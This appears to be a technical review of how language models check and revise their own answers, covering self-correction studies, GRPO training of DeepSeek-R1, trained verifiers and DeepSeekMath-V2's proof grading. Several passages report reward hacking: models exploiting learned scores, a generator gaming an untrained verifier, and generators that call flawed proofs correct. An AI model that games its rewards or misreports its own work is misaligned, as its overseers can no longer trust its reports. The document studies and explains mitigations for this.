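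In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the generation-verification gap as the rise in accuracy when a program keeps only the answers that the model approves. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and 40 are right. If it approves 30 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, then 30 of the 45 it keeps are right, or 67%, and the gap is 27 points. If it approves 30 right answers and 45 wrong ones, which is 75% of each, accuracy among the 75 it keeps is still 40% and the gap is zero. Filtering raises accuracy only if the model approves a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

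Sudoku is the standard example of a task where checking an answer should be much easier than finding one. Solving a puzzle may involve trying many combinations, but checking a completed grid only requires confirming that each row, column and block contains every number once. Song and colleagues gave 4×4 puzzles to several models without post-training. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers by its own judgements raised that by 17 points. For the versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer, filtering produced a gain of about zero. A task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check. The researchers suspect that most models had seen people check mathematics during pretraining, but not Sudoku grids.

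The gap between writing and checking is even wider for a program with tests, because a computer can run the tests and the model needs no judgement of its own. Written proofs are harder to judge, but models are still somewhat better at checking them than at writing them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), human experts marked the individual steps of three models' solutions to very hard mathematics problems, and each model then judged its own steps. All three models agreed with the experts on a larger share of steps than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have agreed with the experts exactly as often as its steps were correct, so each model must have caught more bad steps than it wrongly rejected good ones.

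Checking helps little with factual questions, because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact it never learned. On 3,610 trivia questions, Song and colleagues found that self-checking raised accuracy by less than one point for every Qwen-2 model they tested, including one that answered 41% of the questions correctly.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, show that whether checking helps depends on how well a model has learned the fact. They trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. With too little training, the models could neither recognise the right answer nor produce it. With more, they could recognise it before they could produce it, and with enough they could usually do both. The researchers saw the same progression when they asked models from the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families about share prices, basketball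 scores and lottery numbers, some of which people write about much more than others.

In the middle range, a model may correctly answer "Is it X?" but fail at "What is it?" This ability helps someone who already has a candidate answer, but it helps much less in self-checking, because the model must produce the right answer before it can recognise it. A model can also keep accepting an outdated answer. After Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer to an open question but still accepted the old one as correct too.

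### The first attempts, using prompts alone

In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, the same model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, with no additional training. This assumes that the model is already a good enough judge of its own answers. The paper reported gains of 5 to 40 percentage points over single answers from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined this and similar methods in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They tested models on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. In one version, a program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the revisions once the answer was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to change its answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

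| Model and test | First answer | One round of revision | Two rounds | Revision with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

If a model revises only the answers that the answer key marks wrong, it never changes a right one, so d in the formula is zero and revision can't lower accuracy. The model also learns from the key which options to rule out. A CommonSenseQA question has five options, so a model that learns its choice was wrong has four left and, with two rounds of revision, two more guesses. Random guessing would fix half the errors and raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached using the key. Huang and colleagues traced the gains reported for two earlier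 methods, RCI and Reflexion, to this use of the answer key.

Huang and colleagues objected that one of Self-Refine's tests used an unclear first prompt. The test asked for text containing all of 20 to 30 given words, but only the later prompt for criticism made clear that every word had to appear. The model's coverage of the words rose from 44% to 67% with revision. When they put the full instruction in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 reached 81.8% in one call. Adding Self-Refine's revision steps lowered the score to 75.1% and took seven calls.

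They also argued that revision should be judged against other uses of the same amount of computation. In multi-agent debate, three copies of a model criticise one another's answers. This method scored 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses, while taking the most common answer from nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

### Was it the wording?

Many of these prompts hinted that the answer was wrong, for example by telling the model to "find problems with your answer". Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that revision does help if the prompt is neutral and the temperature is zero, so the model always picks the most probable token. With those changes, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA no longer fell sharply. When the model reasoned step by step from the start, revision raised its score from 75.92% to 76.00% if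 it gave its verdict before its reasons, and to 76.49% if it gave its reasons first. On a test of 1,221 questions, those gains amount to one and seven more correct answers.

Neutral wording mainly kept self-checking from lowering accuracy, and it didn't always do that. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo, at zero temperature, that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect", its GSM8K accuracy still fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round of self-checking.

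Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, challenged ten models' answers on seven tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 8 points when the challenge was "Are you sure?" and 23 points when it was "I don't think so, are you sure?" The models showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, but because 88% of its answers were right at first, its accuracy still fell by 6 points.

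### Models that nobody had trained to revise

A stronger reply to Huang and colleagues is that the models they tested had been rewarded in training for good first answers but never taught to improve bad ones. On this view, r and d depend on training and can change. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) supports this view. It found no earlier work in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks, but it did find success after large-scale fine-tuning and where reliable outside feedback was available. The original negative result therefore does not cover models such as o1, whose training rewards useful checking.

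With prompts alone and no outside feedback, newer models do better on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five recent models reconsider their answers to several kinds of problem. The gains were largest on SAT puzzles, which ask for a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a list of conditions. As with Sudoku, a solution can be hard to find, but a model can check one by going through the conditions. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%. Gemini 3 Pro started at 97.0% and still reached 100% because it changed no right answers to wrong ones, in which case the formula sets no upper limit on p.

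Results were less consistent on BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On its multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 20% of its wrong answers but changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision improves accuracy only if the model starts below 34%. It started at 35.0% and finished at 34.5%. Across the BBEH tasks, the average gain tended to be larger where two other language models rated answers as easier to check. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a vote that used the same number of calls, so voting, a simpler method, might have produced some of the gains.

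Revising its own answers can still make a model less accurate on hard mathematics if it already does well. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Self-Refine on 170 competition problems, using models released as recently as 2026. GPT-5.4 mini with thinking off rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, but DeepSeek-V4 Flash with thinking on fell from 88.8% to 83.5%. Part of GPT-5.4 mini's gain may come from working through each problem at greater length, since it scored 50.6% in one attempt with thinking on.

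Better checking can raise the break-even point. Zou and colleagues' own method substitutes the answer back into the problem's conditions, reviews the reasoning step by step, and uses mathematical software for the calculations. Across seven model settings, it corrected 40.3% of wrong answers and spoiled 4.1% of right ones, which gives a break-even point of about 91% starting accuracy. It produced no net change for the DeepSeek model that started at 88.8%.

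Another way to reduce d is to demand more evidence before changing an answer. Ma and Zhang started from the majority vote over 16 samples and replaced it only if enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different answer. When the same model made those attempts by reasoning again, they seldom changed the vote. When the model instead wrote programs and a computer ran them, requiring five of the eight to agree repaired 2.8 answers per 100 and spoiled 0.7. Requiring six repaired 2.6 and spoiled none, but so few answers changed that the true rate of spoiled answers may not be zero.

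## How are models trained to check and revise when the right answer is known?

Prompts and voting rules rely on the checking skill a model already has. When developers have questions with known answers, they can train the model to correct more of its wrong answers and change fewer of its right ones. Most use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which scores only the final answer, not the checking.

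### Scoring answers automatically

Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the sum of the prime numbers below 20. The model works through the problem and puts its final answer in a marked box. A short program compares that answer with 77 and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the function on inputs with known outputs and returns 1 only if every output matches. Some developers give partial credit when a function passes only some of the tests. In both tasks, the program doesn't check how the model reached its answer.

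According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained R1 on about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program can't easily tell whether one is correct.

DeepSeek also avoided learned scoring models for reasoning tasks, because a model in training tends to exploit flaws in the scoring and collect reward without getting better. When the company trained with a learned score for helpfulness, the score kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

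### One GRPO update, step by step

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts' rewards. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to predict, from a partly written answer, the reward that the finished answer will earn. GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses the average reward of the attempts instead of that prediction, which saves memory and computing. DeepSeek adds that the prediction is especially hard for models that revise, because a model may later contradict the first part of its response.

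GRPO gives each attempt a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and two are right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, regardless of how useful its step was.

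The size of the push depends on how rare success was.

| Right attempts out of eight | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every attempt's score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt. Questions that the model never solves are therefore useless for this kind of training.

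GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model. Let ρ be the probability of an attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, and let A be its advantage. Training tries to increase the smaller of two quantities:

ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A

The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, a right attempt stops contributing to the update once it has become 20% more probable, and a wrong one stops once it has become 20% less probable. DeepSeek set ε to 10, a far looser limit, in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning. It found that low values cut off learning for many tokens, while high values could make training unstable.

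A further term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek gave this term a small weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over a long run.

In each training step, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, it made about 5.3 million attempts. The run used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, which DeepSeek estimates cost $202,000 at an assumed rental rate of $2 per chip per hour. The later stages that produced R1 brought the total to $294,000, not counting the pretraining of the base model.

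### How checking can emerge from a reward for the answer

The $80 jacket with 25% off and 10% tax shows how this can work. Suppose seven of the eight attempts begin by combining the two percentages into 15% off. Six of these stop at the wrong price, $68. The seventh continues with "Wait, the tax applies to the lower price" and ends at $66. The eighth avoids the mistake and also gets $66.

Two attempts are right, so the advantages are the same as before. The check appears in one attempt, which has an advantage of +1.73. The mistake appears in seven attempts, whose advantages add up to 1.73 − (6 × 0.58), or about −1.73. The update makes the check more likely and the mistake less likely, although the scoring program evaluated neither. If a check had replaced $66 with $68, that attempt would have had a negative advantage. Over many questions, the reward therefore favours checks that correct answers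 over checks that make them wrong.

It also rewards some checks that don't affect the result, because the advantage can't distinguish them from checks that do. If the eighth attempt had confirmed its correct answer three times, all three confirmations would have received +1.73.

This training works only if the model produces a check by chance at least occasionally. R1-Zero's base model had probably seen many checks in its pretraining text, which contained a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in that text included answers written by OpenAI's models.

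To rule out the influence of earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version Qwen's developers tuned to follow instructions. This is good evidence that the gains don't depend on copying from reasoning models, but the comparison doesn't show how often the model checked its work.

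The results also depend on the base model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and their responses became repetitive as they grew longer. Larger models then improved substantially. Researchers still dispute whether such training adds new abilities or makes existing ones more dependable.

DeepSeek measured the growth of checking in R1-Zero by counting how often it used ten words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count rose five- to seven-fold during training. Responses also became much longer, which could account for part of the rise.

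The model almost never used the word "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more often after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it attributes a jump in both accuracy and response length to this change. The "aha moment" came at about the same time as the higher limit, but DeepSeek didn't test whether the limit led the model to use "wait" more often.

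The gains were clearest on hard problems. On the hardest of MATH's five levels, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% over the run, while the easier levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the released model in more stages, starting again from the base model. It first fine-tuned on a few thousand of R1-Zero's chains with right answers, which human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten in a conversational style. Reinforcement learning followed, with an extra reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning samples, kept only those with right answers, added some 200,000 samples of writing and other general tasks, and fine-tuned on the combined set. A last round of reinforcement learning combined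 automatic checks with learned scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the learned scores only in the final 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit them.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Fine-tuned on the rewritten examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
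| Fine-tuned on 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, after the last round | 79.8% | 87.6% |

Training on the rewritten examples made the model's output more pleasant to read but its mathematics much worse, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. DeepSeek chose first-person examples that included reflection and verification, and it warns that R1's vivid style mainly reflects these choices. R1-Zero is therefore better evidence than R1 that checking can emerge by itself.

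Smaller models improved more from copying R1 than from their own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 800,000 samples, and it scored 72.6% on AIME. A Qwen model of the same size, trained instead with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, scored 47.0%.

### Why DeepSeek dropped tree search

Before settling on this method, DeepSeek tried to train a model with Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo and AlphaZero also used. The model split its answer into marked steps, and a program explored different continuations from each step. A value model estimated which partial answers were promising. DeepSeek planned to train both models on the answers the search found, then search again with the improved models.

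The method ran into two problems. First, a Go or chess position has a limited number of legal moves, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with every token. DeepSeek therefore capped how far the search could branch from each step, but the model tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. Second, the search depended on the value model at every step, and DeepSeek couldn't train one accurate enough for the cycle to keep improving the model.

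DeepSeek had similar trouble with process reward models, which score each step of an answer. In general reasoning, it is hard to define where a step ends and to check automatically whether it is right. A model in training can also easily exploit the scores. Process reward models helped rank finished answers, but in DeepSeek's experiments the benefit didn't justify the extra computation during training.

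DeepSeek doesn't rule out either approach, and it found that tree search with an already trained value model can improve answers at inference. R1 instead explores within a single chain of thought, where it tries one line of reasoning, rejects it and starts another. No outside program has to define or score the steps.

### Why imitating corrections fails

RLVR teaches revision only indirectly. A more direct approach is to fine-tune a model on wrong answers paired with corrections. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared this approach with a reinforcement-learning method called SCoRe. The fine-tuned model repaired a fixed set of faulty programs nearly as well as the SCoRe model, but it was worse than the base model at revising programs it had just written.

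A fixed set of practice errors doesn't match the model's own errors, which change as it trains. The remedy is to train on-policy, which means on text that the current model has just written.

With on-policy training alone, a model can avoid learning to revise by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards a right second attempt while holding first attempts close to those of the original model, so the model has to learn to change its answers. The second rewards both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a matching penalty for the reverse.

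On MATH, SCoRe's second attempts were 4.4 points more accurate than its first. The model had mostly learned to leave right answers alone. The rate of changing right answers to wrong ones fell from 15.8% for the base model to 1.4%, while the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 9.5% to 14.5%.

### Starting the habit with a few thousand examples

Imitation can still be useful as a first step. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it to teach small models a fixed routine of solving the problem, checking the answer, and trying again if the check fails. It then used reinforcement learning to improve the checks and corrections.

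The researchers built the training examples from each model's own mistakes. They sampled five responses to each problem, then assembled sequences of one or more wrong attempts, each followed by a check that rejected it, ending with a right attempt and a check that accepted it. Problems that were harder for the model got longer sequences, with up to four attempts. During fine-tuning, the researchers excluded the wrong attempts from the loss, so the model learned to write the checks and the final solution without learning to make the mistakes.

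Existing models tended to check an answer by solving the problem again, which can repeat the same error. Ma and colleagues preferred to teach checks that test the answer directly. One problem is to find a number such that 27 plus twice the number is 39. To check the answer 6, the model doubles it, adds 27 and gets 39.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. For comparison, it includes the same models after fine-tuning on a similar number of long chains of thought from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model.

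| Model | Before | Copying QwQ's chains | S2R, fine-tuning only | S2R with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0 | 51.4 | 49.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 51.2 | 60.4 | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 84.4 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 81.6% after fine-tuning on only 3,111 examples, but learning to check probably explains little of the gain. Training the model to copy QwQ's chains produced almost the same rise, and the version that Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions scored 83.2%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had extensive mathematical training, and both kinds of long worked example seem to have brought out ability that was already there. Llama, which had no such specialised training, gained 1.6 points from the same procedure.

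After fine-tuning alone, the Qwen mathematics model corrected 6.5% of its wrong first answers and changed 2.0% of its right ones to wrong ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if fewer than about 77% of first answers are right. If those rates apply to MATH500, about 82% of the model's first answers must already have been right, and revision slightly lowered its accuracy. Reinforcement learning on about 10,000 further problems raised the share of wrong answers corrected to 13.6% and halved the share of right answers lost to 1.0%, which raised the threshold to about 93%. At these new rates, revision adds about 1.5 percentage points to accuracy.

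These figures come from training that rewarded only the last answer in a response. Ma and colleagues also tried rewarding every attempt and every verdict separately. The same model's verdicts then became more accurate (74.6% compared with 66.5%), but the model corrected slightly fewer answers and scored a point lower on MATH500. They suggest that rewarding only the outcome leaves a capable model freer to explore, while step-by-step rewards suit weaker models.

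The habit carried over to other subjects better than the ability to spot errors did. On FOLIO, a test of logical reasoning, the Qwen model's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 61.6%, but the share of its wrong answers that it caught fell from 32% to 29% after reinforcement learning.

### Training a model only to check

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained models to solve and to check separately. They used GRPO, with eight attempts per question, on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They rewarded one copy of each model for solving mathematics problems, as is usual, and the other only for correctly judging whether an answer was right.

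The model judged answers it had generated at that point in training. A program labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the answer key. Chen and colleagues dropped questions on which every attempt was wrong and gave the model equal numbers of right and wrong answers to judge. Without this balance, a weak model could get most of the reward by rejecting every answer, and a strong one by accepting every answer.

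Both copies then solved problems from six mathematics tests. The table gives their average accuracy and the average number of tokens per response.

| Model | Trained to solve: accuracy | Tokens | Trained to check: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 |

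On average, the models trained only to check answers were about as accurate as those trained to solve problems, and the largest checker used about a quarter as many tokens. The 7-billion-parameter checker scored lower than the solver on AIME 2025 (11.7% versus 18.1%) but higher on MATH500 (74.7% versus 70.9%).

Chen and colleagues also had the models judge solutions written by a different model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The figures are the percentages of verdicts that were correct.

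| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve does not improve checking, but learning to check does improve solving. The first claim holds for the two smaller models but not for the 7-billion-parameter model, where practice at solving raised checking accuracy by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from practice at checking. They didn't test larger models, so it is unclear whether the difference disappears with size.

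The second half is harder to assess because the comparison of solving accuracy left out the untrained models. In a separate experiment with majority voting, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 52.2% on MATH500, the solver 54.2% and the checker 55.2%. Matching the solver is a modest achievement if the solver gained only two points.

Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to better judgement about when a check is needed. As evidence, they report that the checker recovered more often than the solver or the untrained model when GPT-4.1 inserted errors into partly finished solutions to 1,545 problems. The difference in rewards may also contribute, and is a simpler explanation. Rewarding correct solutions often makes a model write more, as it did with R1-Zero, while rewarding verdicts does not directly encourage longer solutions.

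Alternating between solving and checking practice worked best. When Chen and colleagues trained models this way, average accuracy reached 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes, 0.9 to 2.5 points above solving practice alone. Mixing both rewards into every training step was less effective, and it lowered the largest model's accuracy to 37.2%.

### Training a critic with the solution in view

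Rewarding a model for correct verdicts trains it to identify wrong answers, but not to locate the errors in them. A generator needs the error's location to rewrite the answer. Answer keys don't contain critiques, so developers have had to pay human experts or use a stronger model to write them.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found a way to get critiques from the model itself. A model that can't find the flaw in a solution often can when it is also given a correct one, because it only has to compare the two. They used the model with the correct solution as the teacher and the same model without it as the student.

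The student reads a problem and an attempted answer, then writes a verdict and a critique. At each token, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards those of the teacher, which has seen the reference solution. A second part of the loss rewards correct verdicts. After training, the student no longer needs reference solutions.

As with SCoRe, the results depended on which model wrote the training text. When Wu and Raghunathan instead fine-tuned the student on critiques written by the teacher, the verifier brought no gains. They explain that a student trained this way is never trained to continue from its own, less informed sentences. Rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only slightly, as did adding a reward from a separate model that graded the critiques, an idea other researchers had developed for proofs.

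They tested the verifier in a loop of up to 20 rounds of verification and refinement, with Qwen3-8B as the generator. They used two groups of about 150 mathematics problems, both chosen because Qwen3-8B did badly on them. It solved the "hard" problems less than 20% of the time and none of the "hardest" ones in 32 attempts.

With an untrained Qwen3-8B as the verifier, the loop scored 20.6% on the hard problems. Training the verifier raised that score to 27.4% and roughly doubled the score on the hardest problems, to 5.5%. The much larger Qwen3-32B, answering without a verifier, scored 17.8% on the hard problems and 2.7% on the hardest. The gains were larger on science questions from SciKnowEval, selected in the same way.

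| System | Hardest science questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The larger models had neither the special training nor the extra rounds. Qwen3-32B uses about four times as much computing per token as Qwen3-8B, but the loop can generate up to 21 answers. If all the answers are equally long, the small model may use five times as much computing as the large one, not counting the critiques. The comparison shows that a trained verifier can make up for a smaller generator, but it doesn't show that this takes less computing.

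The experiments also show why loops with untrained verifiers stall. Over the rounds, the untrained verifier's scores kept rising while the share of right answers stayed flat, because the generator was learning to raise the verifier's scores rather than to solve the problem. When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same proportion of answers, the share of accepted answers that were right was three to five times higher with the trained one. With the trained verifier, that share also rose over the rounds.

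One problem is to count the triples of whole numbers from 1 to 5 that make a certain product not divisible by 4. The correct count is 48, but the generator answered 54. The untrained verifier first rejected this answer, then multiplied some numbers itself, got 54, and ended its critique by calling the answer correct. The trained verifier also rejected the answer, and identified that the solution had mishandled the cases where some factors are even. The trained verifier's critiques were not always sound. In a problem about a slow watch, it correctly rejected the final answer but criticised a figure of 140 hours and then gave 140 hours as the right value.

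Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with correct ones from the answer key to measure how much the critiques themselves contributed. On the hard problems, untrained critiques added 5.2 points over telling the generator only that its answer appeared to be wrong, and trained critiques added another 3.2.

### Training the generator inside the loop

Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator too. They started with a Qwen3-8B model already trained with ordinary RLVR on the same training problems until it stopped improving. They ran it through the whole loop with the trained verifier, whose parameters stayed fixed, and rewarded the generator if the last answer was right.

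The generator's first-attempt accuracy, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. Using the same extra compute for additional ordinary RLVR brought no gain. By the last round of the loop, the newly trained generator solved 27.3% of the hardest problems, compared with 16.1% for the generator given extra RLVR.

The generator could have earned its reward by relying on the verifier, without improving its first answers. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that its first answers improved because learning from criticism builds more general reasoning skills. Another likely reason is the way GRPO calculates advantages. If every independent attempt at a problem is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Feedback can lead some of those attempts to a right answer, so the model can learn from problems that ordinary RLVR could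 no longer use.

Most of the improvement in first answers occurred even without the trained verifier. In a further test that pooled both groups of problems, the generator served as its own verifier during training, without seeing any reference solutions. First-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% when the trained verifier was used, or about four-fifths of the gain. The trained verifier made more difference in later rounds. After 20 rounds, accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without it.

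Training also determined whether the generator could use criticism. Wu and Raghunathan compared the loop with sampling the same number of independent answers and keeping one that the verifier accepted. The loop did better for the original Qwen3-8B and for the generator trained inside the loop. Independent answers did better for the generator trained only with ordinary RLVR, because that training rewarded good first answers and never included feedback.

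Wu and Raghunathan ran this training only once, on models with at most 8 billion parameters and problems chosen for their difficulty, so the size of the gains may not carry over to larger models or ordinary questions. Even when the generator acted as its own verifier, its reward came from comparing the last answer with the answer key.

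## How are they trained when there is no answer key?

RLVR rewards a right final answer however the model reached it. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, and training then makes that method more likely. An answer key also doesn't help with proofs, essays or research. A proof question usually states the conclusion, so a grader can mark only the reasoning.

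Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, and often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. The researchers trained a model to grade proofs, then used its grades as the reward for writing them. The resulting model, DeepSeekMath-V2, came out in November 2025.

### A verifier trained on expert scores

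The team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a random sample on a three-point scale:

- 1 for a complete proof with every step justified
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or leaves out details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

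The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. It never sees a reference solution, so it can also judge proofs of problems that nobody has solved. If its response has the required format, its reward in training is

1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

For a proof that the experts scored 0.5, the verifier earns 1 for answering 0.5, and 0.5 for answering either 0 or 1.

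This reward does not depend on the list of faults. Suppose line 5 of a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the experts score the proof 0. A verifier could miss this error, object to a valid step in line 2, score the proof 0 and still receive the full reward. Anyone who used its criticism to repair the proof would rewrite the wrong line.

### Checking the reported faults

Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with meta-verification, which grades the verifier's criticism. Experts scored a set of the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported faults existed and justified the verifier's score. The team trained a meta-verifier on these expert scores, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a right score supported only by an invented fault in line 2 would earn nothing.

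On proofs held back from training, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs stayed just as accurate. The meta-verifier gave those grades, and the verifier had just trained to raise them, so an independent grader might have found a smaller improvement. Wu and Raghunathan gained little from using a similar reward to train their much smaller verifier.

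Meta-verification relies on the assumption that judging a stated fault is easier than finding one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, using gpt-oss-120b on solutions to research-level problems. When the model judged whole solutions, it ranked a bad one as more suspect than a good one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it judged one proposed error at a time, it scored 90% on the same measure.

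### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

The team next trained a generator to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its reward. The generator could improve a proof when given the flaws the verifier had found. But when it wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, it tended to label the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws.

Shao and colleagues therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. Each response contains a proof followed by an analysis in the verifier's format, and earns

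0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score starts at 1, is reduced by the difference between the generator's score for its own response and the verifier's score, and is then multiplied by the meta-verification grade of the analysis. The table is based on the assumption that a generator that gives the right score also describes the faults correctly, so the fourth row shows the most such a response could earn.

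| Verifier's score for the proof | Score the generator claims | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sound) | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 | 1 |
| 1 (sound) | 0 | 0.76 + 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 (failed) | 0 | 0 + 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 (failed) | 1 | 0 + 0 | 0 |

A generator that fails to produce a sound proof scores higher if it admits the failure, but a sound proof that it recognises as sound scores 0.76 higher still. The best strategy is therefore to find and repair faults before finishing the response. The prompt includes the grading scale, an instruction to do this, and a warning that the worst response is a wrong solution presented as correct.

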